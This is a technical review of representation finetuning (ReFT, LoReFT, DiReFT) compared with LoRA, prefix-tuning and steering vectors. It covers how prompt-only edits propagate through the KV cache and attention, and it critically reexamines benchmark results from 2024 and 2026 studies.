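3. From layer 17 on, all 20 positions have changed activations, and so changed keys and values. Counting one key-value entry per layer and position, the cache holds 640 entries for the prompt, and 324 of them can now differ from the base model's.
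4. The model predicts the first answer token from position 20. Because this is an edited position, the edit reaches the prediction directly along the residual stream, as well as through attention.
5. The first answer token enters the model at position 21. In layers 1 to 15 it finds only unchanged keys and values, so its activations there are those the base model would compute for the same text. In layer 16 it attends to the edited positions for the first time. Its own keys and values then change from layer 17 on, and later tokens can pick up the edit from them second-hand.
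6. As soon as one word of the answer differs from what the base model would have written, later tokens also attend to different text, and this affects all the layers, including the first 15.

The choice of positions matters a lot in step 3. If the edit acts only at positions 19 and 20, the causal mask keeps positions 1 to 18 unchanged, and only 34 of the 640 entries can change. Editing the first tokens spreads a change over the whole prompt. The last tokens are useful because their activations can already contain information from the whole prompt, and the last one produces the first word of the answer.

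The effect of the cache is hard to separate from the effect of the text. If an edit makes a model open its answer with a German word, the rest may well be in German even if someone restores the base model's cache right after that word.

### How much one position can carry

An appendix to *ReFT* tests how much text a very small edit can make a model reproduce. The edit acts at one layer, on the last prompt token only. It sets the activation's coordinate along one learned direction to a learned number, whatever that coordinate was before. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model, this takes 4,097 trained numbers, 4,096 for the direction and one for the coordinate's new value. The prompt is a meaningless label, "ALIC#ID1->", and the edit is trained to make the model continue it with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

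With the edit at most layers, the model reproduced the first 2,048 tokens of the book without a mistake. Beyond that length, the 7-billion-parameter model failed abruptly, perhaps because its pretraining included no longer sequences. The 13-billion-parameter model did better, up to 2,560 tokens.

The book was very probably in the training data, and each correct sentence helps the model recall the next, so one vector did not have to store all that text. Recall was much worse when the words were scrambled, and with random tokens it reached only 128 tokens.

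The random sequence is nevertheless the more telling result. The text written so far gives the base model no clue to the next random token, so the information has to come from the edited position, through attention. If each token is equally likely to be any of the 32,000 in the vocabulary, 128 of them amount to about 1,900 bits. (*ReFT* itself claims only "over 128 bits".)

A companion test replaced the long text with a codebook. Each prompt contained a different ID number, and the model had to answer with the random token assigned to that ID. One edit of the same kind could store up to 256 ID-token pairs, with near-perfect recall at layer 20 of the larger model. *ReFT* calls the learned number "input-dependent" here, although its own description of the edit makes that number a constant. The amount the edit adds does vary, as it does with a patch. After the edit, the coordinate is the same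 for every ID, so the information that distinguishes the IDs must come from the rest of the activation and the other prompt tokens.

These tests show what one position can hold after 1,000 passes over the training data, which doesn't mean one position is enough in practice. *ReFT* reports that on its actual tasks, editing a single position always did worse than editing several.

A vector at one position can also specify a task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model prompts with a few worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals. They saved an activation from the last position and patched it into a prompt without examples, and the model performed the task on a new input. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect using a small set of attention heads. They averaged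 each head's output over many example prompts and added the sum of these averages at the last position. Most of the tasks had answers of about one word, which the model can predict directly from the edited position. These results are good evidence that one vector can select a function, but they provide little evidence about whether it can control a long text.

### What an added prefix cannot do

Prefix-tuning, an older method that works through attention alone, places trained vectors in front of the real tokens in every layer and leaves the weights frozen. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, contrasts it with adapters that add vectors directly to the activations. A prefix amounts to extra entries in the KV cache, so the theory of what prefixes can and can't do is a good starting point for understanding prompt edits.

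The main result, from *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023), is that a prefix reduces the attention on all the real tokens, the "content", by the same factor. The softmax divides the exponential of each token's score by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. A prefix adds a term to that sum but doesn't change the content tokens' scores. If the prefix takes a share *a* of the attention, each content token's weight is therefore multiplied by 1 − *a*. For example, if three content tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a prefix takes half the attention, their weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which are in the same ratio as before.

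The output of the attention head becomes

(1 − *a*)*t* + *au*

where *t* is the output without the prefix and *u* is the prefix's value vector. The content influences *a*, but *u* is the same for every input. A prefix of one vector can therefore only push the head's output towards a fixed point, and a longer prefix gives a few such points to mix.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91 per cent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but prefix-tuning achieved 0 per cent. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

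Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. One model was trained on four tasks without any indication of which to perform, and prefixes made it perform the right one 90 to 98 per cent of the time. In a 40-layer model, a prefix got the model to combine two of the tasks, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, 93 per cent of the time. A prefix failed to teach the model to count how often each digit occurs, scoring 1 per cent. In a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA on the MLPs reached 92 per cent on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0.

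The proof covers a single attention layer, so it is less clear how far these limits extend to large models. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that prefixes in lower layers change the queries, keys and values of higher ones, so attention among content tokens can shift there. Petrov and colleagues derive the shift for two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix adds terms to each attention score that depend on the query token alone or the key token alone, but it only rescales the part that depends on both, which full fine-tuning can change in other ways.

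In the first version of their abstract, they called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but they changed "strictly" to "potentially" in the April 2024 revision. The title of another 2024 paper by the same three, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, also suggests that prompting can do more in principle than the sorting experiment implies. However, in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence that a pretrained model conditions on, and conclude that some of prompting's limits can be overcome only by changing the weights.

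### Why edits to real tokens escape part of the limit

Petrov's proof depends on the content tokens keeping their keys, and an edit to real prompt tokens changes some of those keys. Suppose the keys of tokens *i* and *j* change by Δ*k*ᵢ and Δ*k*ⱼ. For a query *q* that stays the same, the ratio of the attention on *j* to the attention on *i* is multiplied by

exp(*q* · (Δ*k*ⱼ − Δ*k*ᵢ) / √*d*ₖ)

With a prefix, both changes are zero in that layer and the factor is 1. With an edit, the factor can be anything. If the weights are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an edit that raises the third token's score by about 2.2 multiplies its term in the sum by nine, and the weights become 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5. The third token now gets the most attention, which no prefix in that layer could cause. The other two tokens keep their two-to-one ratio because their keys haven't changed.

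For the 20-token prompt, a narrower version of the limit holds only in layer 16. In that layer, given the same text, an answer token has the same query as it would without the edit, and positions 3 to 18 have their old keys, so the token's relative attention among those 16 positions can't change. From layer 17 on, all the queries and keys can change, and the limit no longer holds.

The value at an edited token also differs from a prefix's because it still depends on the text before that token, whereas a prefix contributes the same *u* in every prompt. With LoReFT, the edit also varies with the activation. A constant steering vector is closer to a prefix in this respect because, ignoring normalisation, it shifts the value by the same amount in every prompt.

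A prompt edit can't change how the model computes answer tokens' queries from their activations, because those weights stay frozen. It can only change the information that answer tokens receive when they attend to the prompt. If a task requires the model to process each answer token in a way the base model never learned, a prompt edit would have to produce the same result indirectly, and the theory doesn't establish whether that is possible.

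### Attention patterns and steering directions

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how steering affects attention in a case study on Gemma2-2B. They trained prompt-only steering vectors (PrOSV), which they typically add at the first two and last two prompt tokens, and compared them with vectors trained to act at all positions. The target concept was references to dates and publication information, and the instruction was "How can I make a cake?" The model processed the same fixed opening of an answer with each type of vector.

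Bao and colleagues applied the vectors after layer 10 and mapped attention in layer 11. With the prompt-only vector, the edited tokens at the end of the prompt attended more to the instruction on most heads, and less to the marker at the start of the text. Otherwise the maps looked much like the base model's. The all-position vector made every token attend heavily to the start marker, and on three of the eight heads the model almost stopped attending to the instruction. Bao and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain why prompt-only vectors damage the model's other abilities less.

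The explanation is plausible, but part of the contrast follows from the arithmetic above. At layer 11, the first layer after the edit, a prompt-only vector can't change the relative attention that an unedited token pays to other unedited tokens, while an all-position vector changes every query and key. Attention maps from later layers, where both kinds of vector can change every query and key, would test the explanation better, as would using more than one concept and one instruction.

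Prompt-only and all-position vectors for the same concept also point in different directions. Their cosine similarity was between 0 and 0.25 in all three models tested, and it moved closer to zero from Gemma2-2B to Gemma2-9B to Qwen2.5-32B. Two random vectors of Gemma2-2B's width typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so values near 0.25 reflect a weak overlap and not pure chance. Vectors trained for the same positions with two different objectives were much more alike, with similarities above 0.5, so training noise alone is unlikely to explain the low similarity between prompt-only and all-position vectors.

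Bao and colleagues conclude that the vectors work by different mechanisms, and the trace above suggests why. An all-position vector is present in the residual stream of the token from which the model predicts the next word, so it can directly raise the scores of words related to the concept. A prompt-only vector can do this only for the first word of the answer. It affects later words through keys and values, and a direction that later attention heads pick up well may not raise a word's score. If this is right, a vector trained for all positions should lose much of its effect when applied to the prompt alone, even at its best strength. Low similarity between the vectors doesn't prove this prediction, because very different vectors can have the same effect.

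### Does the effect fade over a long answer?

Attention weights sum to one, so they are divided between the prompt and a growing answer. If attention were spread evenly, four edited tokens in a 20-token prompt would get 20 per cent of it at the end of the prompt, but only 0.4 per cent after another 1,000 tokens.

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) blame this kind of dilution for prefix-tuning's poor results on modern models. They found that prefixes considerably change attention patterns in deep models but still perform badly, which is evidence against fixed attention being the main problem there. They argue that a long prefix takes too much attention away from the input, while a short one loses influence as the text grows. They therefore move the prefix out of the softmax so that it no longer competes with the input for attention. Across six settings with little training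 data, this method beat prefix-tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points. However, it also replaces the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to removing the dilution.

Dilution does not necessarily remove an edit's effect, because real attention is far from even and later tokens can pick up the edit from earlier answer tokens. For edits to a few tokens, the evidence on long prompts is mixed. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the concept showed up much less in answers steered with Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors than in those steered with all-position vectors on both Gemma models, but the gap was small or absent on Qwen2.5-32B.

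Lanpouthakoun and colleagues expected a prompt-only adapter to lose its effect as the answer grew longer, until the base model's behaviour returned. They trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongWriter, a collection of very long texts. They then tested them on 120 writing prompts that each ask for a particular length, from a few hundred words to many thousands. One score measured how closely the answer matched the requested length, falling to zero if the text was four times that length or only a third of it. A second score, given by another language model, measured quality. The adapters acted on every prompt token in every layer, so the experiment tests the effect of restricting them to the prompt, but not to a few tokens.

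Prompt-only LoRA matched ordinary LoRA on both scores at every length. The gap between the two didn't widen as the requested length increased, as it should have if the influence of the prompt edit faded over the course of the answer.

Prompt-only DiReFT, the simpler low-rank form of ReFT, failed by writing far too much, which is the opposite of what the fading hypothesis predicts. On most requests for 2,000 words or more, it was still writing when it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and on long requests its quality fell below that of the base model. All-position DiReFT improved on the base model at every length without losing quality.

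Lanpouthakoun and colleagues say the DiReFT result confirms their hypothesis because the adapter lost control over length, but the result seems to support the hypothesis less than they claim. If the edit had worn off, the answers should have returned to the base model's usual lengths. Instead, the adapter had a strong but badly targeted effect, making the model write long answers without stopping at the requested length.

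The experiment doesn't show how LoRA's effect lasted through the whole answer. The changed keys and values stay in the cache throughout, so they may have continued to influence the model. But the first few hundred words, written while the prompt still had a large share of the attention, may also have committed the model to a long text with many parts, which it could then continue without the edit. Replacing the prompt's cached keys and values with the base model's halfway through an answer would distinguish these explanations. If the answer still came out at the right length, the text already written would be enough to sustain the effect.

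It is also unknown why LoRA and DiReFT differ. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues first suspected that LoRA succeeds because it adapts the matrices that compute keys and values, and so changes the cache directly, while DiReFT changes it only through the residual stream. But when they trained a prompt-only LoRA on the MLPs alone, which can also affect the cache only through the residual stream, it still followed the requested lengths as well as its all-position counterpart.

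Next they asked whether DiReFT was too small, and raised its rank from 16 to 128. It still wrote at least 7,000 words in every length bracket, and it hit the limit on more than 70 per cent of requests for 2,000 words or more. At rank 128, DiReFT trains about 1.05 million numbers per layer in this model, compared with about 0.88 million for the rank-16 LoRA on the MLPs, so a shortage of parameters is an unlikely explanation. (The write-up is inconsistent about this comparison. A caption puts the MLP-only LoRA ahead of both forms of high-rank DiReFT, while the accompanying text calls them level and, in the next clause, describes the prompt-only form's runaway answers.)

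They conjecture that LoRA's "multiplicative" change reshapes how the model encodes the prompt, whereas DiReFT adds a "fixed signal" that can't convey a particular target length. As worded, the conjecture doesn't fit the formulas. DiReFT replaces *h* with *h* + *B*ᵀ(*Ah* + *b*), where *A* and *B* are thin trained matrices and *b* is a trained vector. Only the *B*ᵀ*b* term is fixed. The rest of the change varies with the activation *h*, just as LoRA's correction *BAx* varies with its input *x*. However, LoRA makes several changes inside each layer, some of them before the MLP's nonlinear step, while DiReFT makes one linear change after the layer has finished. That difference could explain the result, or training could have found a poor solution for DiReFT. The two follow-up experiments don't rule out either explanation.

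## How does representation finetuning work, and how does it compare with LoRA?

Ordinary activation patching needs a second prompt that already produces the right activation. Most tasks have no such prompt, so ReFT learns the activation values instead.

### From a patch to a trained edit

The subspace version of patching that ReFT builds on is called a distributed interchange intervention. If *h* is the activation in the current run and *h*′ the activation from the other run, the model continues with

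*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Rh*′ − *Rh*)

The *r* orthonormal rows of *R* (each of length one and perpendicular to the others) span the subspace, and *Rh* and *Rh*′ are the coordinates of the two activations along those rows. The term in brackets is the difference between these coordinates, and *R*ᵀ converts it back into a full-sized vector. The edited activation has the coordinates of *h*′ inside the subspace and is the same as *h* in every direction perpendicular to it.

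For example, suppose *h* has three dimensions and *R* has a single row, (0.6, 0.8, 0). If *h* = (2, 1, 5) and *h*′ = (9, 2, 0), their coordinates along the row are 2 and 7. The edit adds 5 times the row, or (3, 4, 0), to *h*, giving (5, 5, 5). This result has the same coordinate along the row as *h*′, 7, but is otherwise unlike *h*′. To find a useful *R*, researchers use distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rows by gradient descent until the swap makes the model give the other prompt's answer.

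All that the formula takes from the other run is *Rh*′, a list of *r* numbers. *ReFT* replaces this list with the trained values *Sh* + *s*, which gives the LoReFT formula:

*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Sh* + *s* − *Rh*)

In the example, *S* = (1, 0, 1) and *s* = 0 give a target of 2 + 5 = 7, which produces the same edit without a second run. Other tokens get different targets because their *h* is different.

DiReFT, *h* + *B*ᵀ(*Ah* + *b*), drops LoReFT's subtraction of *Rh* and its requirement that the rows be orthonormal, which makes training faster. At equal rank, the two forms can express the same edits. LoReFT becomes DiReFT with *B* = *R*, *A* = *S* − *R* and *b* = *s*. Conversely, choose orthonormal rows *R* that span the rows of *B*, so that *B*ᵀ = *R*ᵀ*T* for some *r* × *r* matrix *T*. Then *S* = *TA* + *R* and *s* = *Tb* reproduce the DiReFT edit. Any difference in their scores must therefore come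 from how well they train or from settings such as layers and positions.

An ablation in *ReFT* is consistent with this. With LLaMA-1 7B, LoReFT averaged 42.6 per cent on four sets of arithmetic word problems. Removing only the subtraction raised the average to 42.9, and removing only the orthonormality constraint lowered it to 42.4. DiReFT, which removes both, scored 40.6, but its settings also differed.

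Removing the dependence on *h* lowered the score more. One variant, a learned patch, sets the coordinates in the subspace to fixed learned numbers, *h* + *R*ᵀ(*s* − *Rh*), and scored 37.1. Another adds a constant vector, *h* + *R*ᵀ*s*, and scored 31.3. Whatever the rank, *R*ᵀ*s* is a single steering vector. The order was the same on the 13-billion-parameter model, where LoReFT scored 49.6, the learned patch 47.4 and the constant vector 39.5. These runs keep the layers and positions fixed, so they nearly isolate the benefit of an input-dependent change. However, all the variants used hyperparameters chosen for LoReFT, which may have put these two at a disadvantage.

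Orthonormal rows also let separate groups of rows write to separate coordinates. In a demonstration, *ReFT* split a rank-8 edit into two groups of four rows. One group learned from 1,000 examples to complete English sentences in German, and the other learned from another 1,000 to follow instructions. With both groups on, the model answered English questions in German, though neither group had trained on that combination. The evidence is a couple of sample answers, so it's hard to know how reliably this works.

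### Training and the choice of positions

Training adjusts only *R*, *S* and *s*. For a prompt *x* and a reference answer *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ, it minimises

−Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the edited model gives to each token. At every step the model sees the reference answer so far and not its own attempt, a practice known as teacher forcing. The sum covers the whole answer, but the edits act only on the prompt. The error at the fiftieth answer token can reach them only by passing back through attention, so training favours edits that leave useful keys and values in the cache. For classification, the model predicts a label from the activation at the first token, and a small classifier trains alongside the edit.

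The user chooses how many tokens to edit at each end of the prompt. In its searches on text-generation tasks, *ReFT* tried equal numbers at each end, from 1 + 1 up to 11 + 11. If a prompt has fewer tokens than the chosen total, the method splits them between the two ends. Since the number of edited tokens is fixed, the extra computation doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. In a timing test, generating 256 tokens took about 0.05 seconds longer with rank-8 edits to the last prompt token in ten layers, whereas a LoRA merged into the model's weights adds no time.

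The user also decides whether to tie the parameters, so that all edited positions in a layer share one function. *ReFT* defines an untied edit as having a separate function for every position. But it also tells users that tying halves the number of parameters, which would mean that an untied edit has only two functions per layer, one for the start of the prompt and one for the end. The published parameter counts show which description fits the experiments.

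LoReFT worked best on LLaMA-7B with tied parameters and interventions at all 32 layers. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so at rank 8, *R* and *S* have 8 × 4,096 parameters each and *s* has 8. That makes 65,544 trained parameters per layer and 2,097,408 in total, which is 0.031 per cent of LLaMA-7B's 6.74 billion and matches the share *ReFT* reports. LoRA trained 0.826 per cent, or about 56 million, in the same comparison.

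DiReFT's best settings were rank 16, eight layers, eleven tokens at each end of the prompt and untied parameters. One function per layer would require 8 × 131,088 = 1,048,704 parameters, and two per layer would require 2,097,408, the same number as LoReFT. With 22 functions per layer, the trained share of the model's parameters would have been about 0.34 per cent instead of the reported 0.031. So "untied" meant one function for each end of the prompt. Besides the method itself, LoReFT and DiReFT differed in rank, layers, tying and probably token positions.

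### The results of 2024

The original experiments used models that are several generations old. The table gives average accuracy, except for instruction-following, where it gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 chose over those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Test | Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DiReFT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, eight tasks | LLaMA-1 7B | – | 74.7 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
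| Commonsense, eight tasks | Llama-3 8B | – | 80.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, four tasks | LLaMA-1 7B | – | 46.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic, four tasks | LLaMA-1 13B | – | 51.1 | 48.0 | 49.6 |
| Instruction-following | Llama-2 7B | 80.93 | 81.48 | 84.85 | 85.60 |
| GLUE, eight tasks | RoBERTa-base | 85.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| GLUE, eight tasks | RoBERTa-large | 88.6 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 88.2 |

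The commonsense tasks are multiple-choice questions that the model answers directly. LoReFT beat LoRA on all eight tasks with LLaMA-1 7B, but about a third of its lead in the average comes from HellaSwag, where it scored 93.1 and LoRA scored 78.1. Its lead over DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the length and direction of the weights separately, was only 2.1 points on LLaMA-1 7B and 1.4 on Llama-3 8B.

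LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model must write out its reasoning before answering. The gap was largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.0 with LoReFT and 37.5 with LoRA. LoReFT was slightly ahead on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test. *ReFT* suggests that editing activations at prompt tokens has less effect as the answer gets longer, or that the task is harder.

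LoReFT beat full fine-tuning by almost five points in the instruction-following test, despite the long answers. It still scored 81.91 when trained on 1,000 examples, a sixty-fourth of the data. RED, another method that edits activations, multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned number and adds another, in every layer and at every token, including the generated ones. With the same number of trained parameters, RED scored 81.69 and LoReFT, which edits only prompt tokens, scored 85.60. Editing generated tokens was evidently not necessary for a good score here, though the two methods also differ in which layers they edit and in the form of the edit.

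The adapters differ little on GLUE, a set of classification tasks. LoReFT scored half a point below LoRA on the smaller RoBERTa model and matched it on the larger one, while training about a sixteenth as many parameters. RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions, and in these experiments LoReFT edited only the first one to eleven tokens, depending on the task.

### How far to trust the comparison

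*ReFT* copied the LoRA and full fine-tuning scores in the table from earlier papers instead of running those baselines itself, which creates differences that could favor either side. LoReFT trained for six passes over the data on commonsense and twelve on arithmetic, while the baselines trained for three. But according to *ReFT*, many adapter papers choose their settings using test scores, which would inflate the copied numbers. *ReFT* chose LoReFT's settings for both benchmarks using 300 held-out GSM8K training problems.

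A rerun with three passes over the training data and an equal number of training steps addresses the first concern. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoReFT's commonsense average fell only from 80.2 to 79.5, so longer training doesn't explain its lead. Its arithmetic average fell from 42.6 to 39.3, which widened its gap behind LoRA from 4.3 points to 7.6.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of which positions are edited. LoReFT edits activations at up to about 14 prompt tokens, while LoRA changes weights and acts on every token. *ReFT* advises users to edit several positions and warns that too many may slow learning, but it reports no scores for runs that differ only in the positions edited, and it doesn't test LoReFT at every position. Its only experiment that varies only the number of positions uses untrained edits and measures running time. The commonsense and instruction-following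 results show that editing a few prompt tokens can be enough for a large improvement, but not whether the same edit would have done better or worse at every token.

### The 2026 tests

Adila and colleagues ran ReFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning themselves on four newer models and compared them with their own post-block edit, which adds *W*₂*W*₁*h* to the residual stream after each layer, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are thin trained matrices. The six tests were three sets of commonsense or reading questions (BoolQ, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge), two sets of math problems (GSM8K and AQuA), and ListOps, which asks for the value of a long nested expression.

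All the adapters had rank 8. ReFT and the post-block edit acted in every layer. They trained about 0.04 per cent of the parameters (0.02 per cent for ReFT on the largest model), roughly a tenth of LoRA's share. Each method was tuned over five learning rates, and each adapter score is the mean of five runs. The table gives the average distance from full fine-tuning, in percentage points. The last column shows a version of the post-block edit that adds only a constant vector in each layer.

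| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block edit | Post-block constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.1 | −2.8 | within 0.9 | −1.7 |

ReFT came last on every model, a reversal of the 2024 results. The post-block edit outperformed LoRA on both 1-billion-parameter models, but LoRA was 1.7 points better on Qwen 3 4B, so the claim that the edit "consistently" outperforms LoRA is too strong.

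Averages over six tests also hide some failures. WinoGrande offers two options, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. ReFT scored 49.3 on the small Llama and 49.2 on Gemma, and all five Gemma runs gave the same accuracy, as would happen if the model always picked the same option. Even full fine-tuning reached only 51.4 there.

WinoGrande also distorts a comparison with LoFiT and JoLA, two very small adapters that edit the outputs of attention heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, they trailed full fine-tuning by an average of about 9 points across six tests, which Adila and colleagues describe as instability at larger scales. But both scored at chance on WinoGrande, almost 40 points behind full fine-tuning. On the other five tests, they trailed by an average of about 3 points. A rank-1 post-block edit of similar size trailed by an average of 0.9 points across all six.

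Adila and colleagues trained the post-block edit and LoRA together, keeping their output directions perpendicular. The combination was the outright best method in only three of nine pairs of model and test, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The paper reports gains of up to 3.8 points over either method alone, which matches BoolQ on the small Llama, where the combination scored 88.5 and a rank-8 LoRA 84.7. But a rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the combination, scored 88.4 on the same test.

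### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

For instruction tuning, Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions with answers. The score is again a win rate, this time against the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo and with a correction for judges' preference for longer answers. (The 2024 test had no such correction, so its scores aren't comparable.)

| Method | Share of parameters trained | Win rate |
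|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.49 |
| Post-block edit, nonlinear, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.34 |
| Post-block edit, linear, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.00 |
| ReFT, rank 16, all layers | 0.05% | 10.96 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26% | 10.52 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.52% | 9.59 |
| ReFT, rank 4, four layers | 0.004% | 9.50 |

The standard errors are about half a point, so the top five rows are too close to rank with confidence. With equal rank and layers, ReFT matched the linear post-block edit, although it had trailed that kind of edit on the six benchmarks. It also no longer had the advantage over full fine-tuning that it showed in 2024. The sparse version, modelled on the settings published in 2024, scored about 1.5 points lower than the full-sized one, but the two differ in both rank and number of layers.

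The reinforcement-learning experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model samples a group of six answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and the questions came from GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 10.2 per cent to 81.5 with LoRA, 84.3 with the linear post-block edit and 84.7 with the nonlinear one. All the adapters had rank 8, but LoRA trained 13 times as many parameters.

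The post-block edit's lead of about three points is larger than the variation between the three random seeds, which was under one point. But 10.2 per cent is a surprisingly low starting point for a model already trained on worked reasoning. The model may have been hitting the limit on answer length or giving its answers in the wrong format. If so, much of the improvement would come from learning to finish within the limit or use the right format rather than from new mathematical skill, and a small adapter might be enough for that. The experiment didn't include ReFT, so it provides no evidence about prompt-only edits in reinforcement learning.

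### Could positions explain ReFT's deficit?

According to the appendix of their 2026 paper, Adila and colleagues chose between applying ReFT to the last prompt token alone, which is the default in the code, and applying it to the first seven and last seven prompt tokens. ReFT therefore edited at most 14 tokens, all in the prompt.

They don't state which positions their own edit applies to. It was probably active at every token, including generated ones, because the formula has no mask and the theory behind the method requires the edit to supply the right difference at every token. If so, the two methods in the benchmark comparison edited different sets of positions, in addition to any other differences between them.

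Adila and Cooper (2025) give a different reason for the gap in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post on an earlier version of the work. They write that ReFT edits the MLP output before it joins the residual stream, and that moving the edit after this point improves the results. But the code example in *ReFT* places the edit on the "block_output", which is the residual stream after the whole layer. The 2026 paper is inconsistent on this point, since it presents the post-block site as an advance on earlier methods but also credits ReFT with finding the residual stream by trial and error. If the ReFT baseline ran as published, both methods edited the same place.

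The constant-vector results avoid this uncertainty, because adding a constant vector has the same effect just before and just after the MLP's output joins the stream. ReFT can also produce any constant vector, by setting *S* = *R*, so it could have matched the constant vector from either site if it had acted at the same positions. But ReFT did worse on average on all four models, despite having about 16 times as many parameters per layer. The remaining possible explanations are the positions and the training.

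Differences in training are a plausible explanation for ReFT's weak results in the 2026 tests. Adila and colleagues used a warm-up and a declining learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not for ReFT or their own edit. LoReFT's original settings included both. The original runs were also far longer. On WinoGrande, ReFT made one pass over about 9,000 examples in the 2026 tests, or roughly 1,200 updates. In 2024, LoReFT made about 32,000 updates on a mixture of commonsense tasks and reached 84.2 per cent on WinoGrande with LLaMA-1 7B. Qwen 3 4B, a much newer model, reached only 64.9 per cent with ReFT in 2026. Editing a few prompt tokens therefore doesn't rule out a good score on this kind of question, although it may have made learning slower.

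ListOps is better evidence for an effect of position. Its training set has 96,000 examples, which gives about 12,000 updates, yet ReFT still trailed full fine-tuning by 16.9, 15.5, 8.4 and 2.8 points on the four models. The post-block edit was never more than 3.1 points behind. Evaluating a long nested expression requires combining numbers and operators from all over the prompt. ReFT edits none of the tokens in the middle, while an all-position edit can change how the model processes each of them.

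If token positions explain the gap between ReFT and the post-block edit, the unedited prompt tokens may matter more in these tests than the unedited answer tokens. GSM8K has the longest answers, so if leaving generated tokens unedited hurt ReFT, it should do badly there. ReFT was level with the post-block edit on GSM8K in two of the four models, but trailed by about 3 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 10 on Gemma.

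The choice of positions could therefore explain a good part of ReFT's deficit, particularly on ListOps, but the 2026 tests can't separate its effect from that of the training recipe. Separating the two would require running the post-block edit at ReFT's 14 positions, or ReFT at every position, with everything else unchanged.

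## What is lost when the same adapter acts only on the prompt?

ReFT and LoRA differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of which positions are adapted. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues ran the cleanest available test of that effect. They trained one adapter that acts on every token and another that acts on all the prompt tokens but no answer tokens, keeping the formula, target modules and rank the same. Any difference in the results then comes from leaving the answer tokens unadapted or from how well each version happened to train.

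The adapters are LoRA and a modified version of DiReFT. In the original DiReFT, an untrained edit already disturbs the model, and early training has to undo this. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues start the edit at zero, as LoRA does, and scale it by 1/√*r* so that roughly the same learning rate works for every rank.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The supervised training used Tülu-3, a general collection of instructions with answers, and OpenThoughts, which contains much longer worked reasoning. The table shows Llama-3.2-1B Instruct's loss per answer token on examples outside the training set, at the best learning rate.

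| Data and adapter | Positions | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3, LoRA | All | 0.805 | 0.797 | 0.790 | – |
| Tülu-3, LoRA | Prompt | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.815 |
| Tülu-3, DiReFT | All | 0.831 | 0.818 | 0.809 | 0.805 |
| Tülu-3, DiReFT | Prompt | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.822 |
| OpenThoughts, LoRA | All | 1.393 | 1.336 | 1.285 | 1.250 |
| OpenThoughts, LoRA | Prompt | 1.482 | 1.453 | 1.434 | 1.426 |

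Prompt-only adapters have a higher loss throughout, though the loss falls as the rank rises. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues write that a higher rank can compensate for the restriction. This is partly true for DiReFT, since the prompt-only version at rank 64 has a lower loss than the all-position version at rank 1. It isn't true for LoRA in these runs, where a rank-64 LoRA on the prompt has a higher loss than a rank-1 LoRA on every token, on both datasets and also for the 8-billion-parameter model on Tülu-3.

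The gap also widens with rank, because extra rank helps the all-position adapter more. On OpenThoughts it grows from 0.089 at rank 1 to 0.176 at rank 64. A gap of 0.176 means the prompt-only model gives a typical reference token about 16 per cent less probability than the all-position model does. On Tülu-3 at rank 16, the reduction is under 3 per cent. The gap may be larger on OpenThoughts because its answers are longer, but they are also a different kind of text, and the experiment doesn't separate the two factors.

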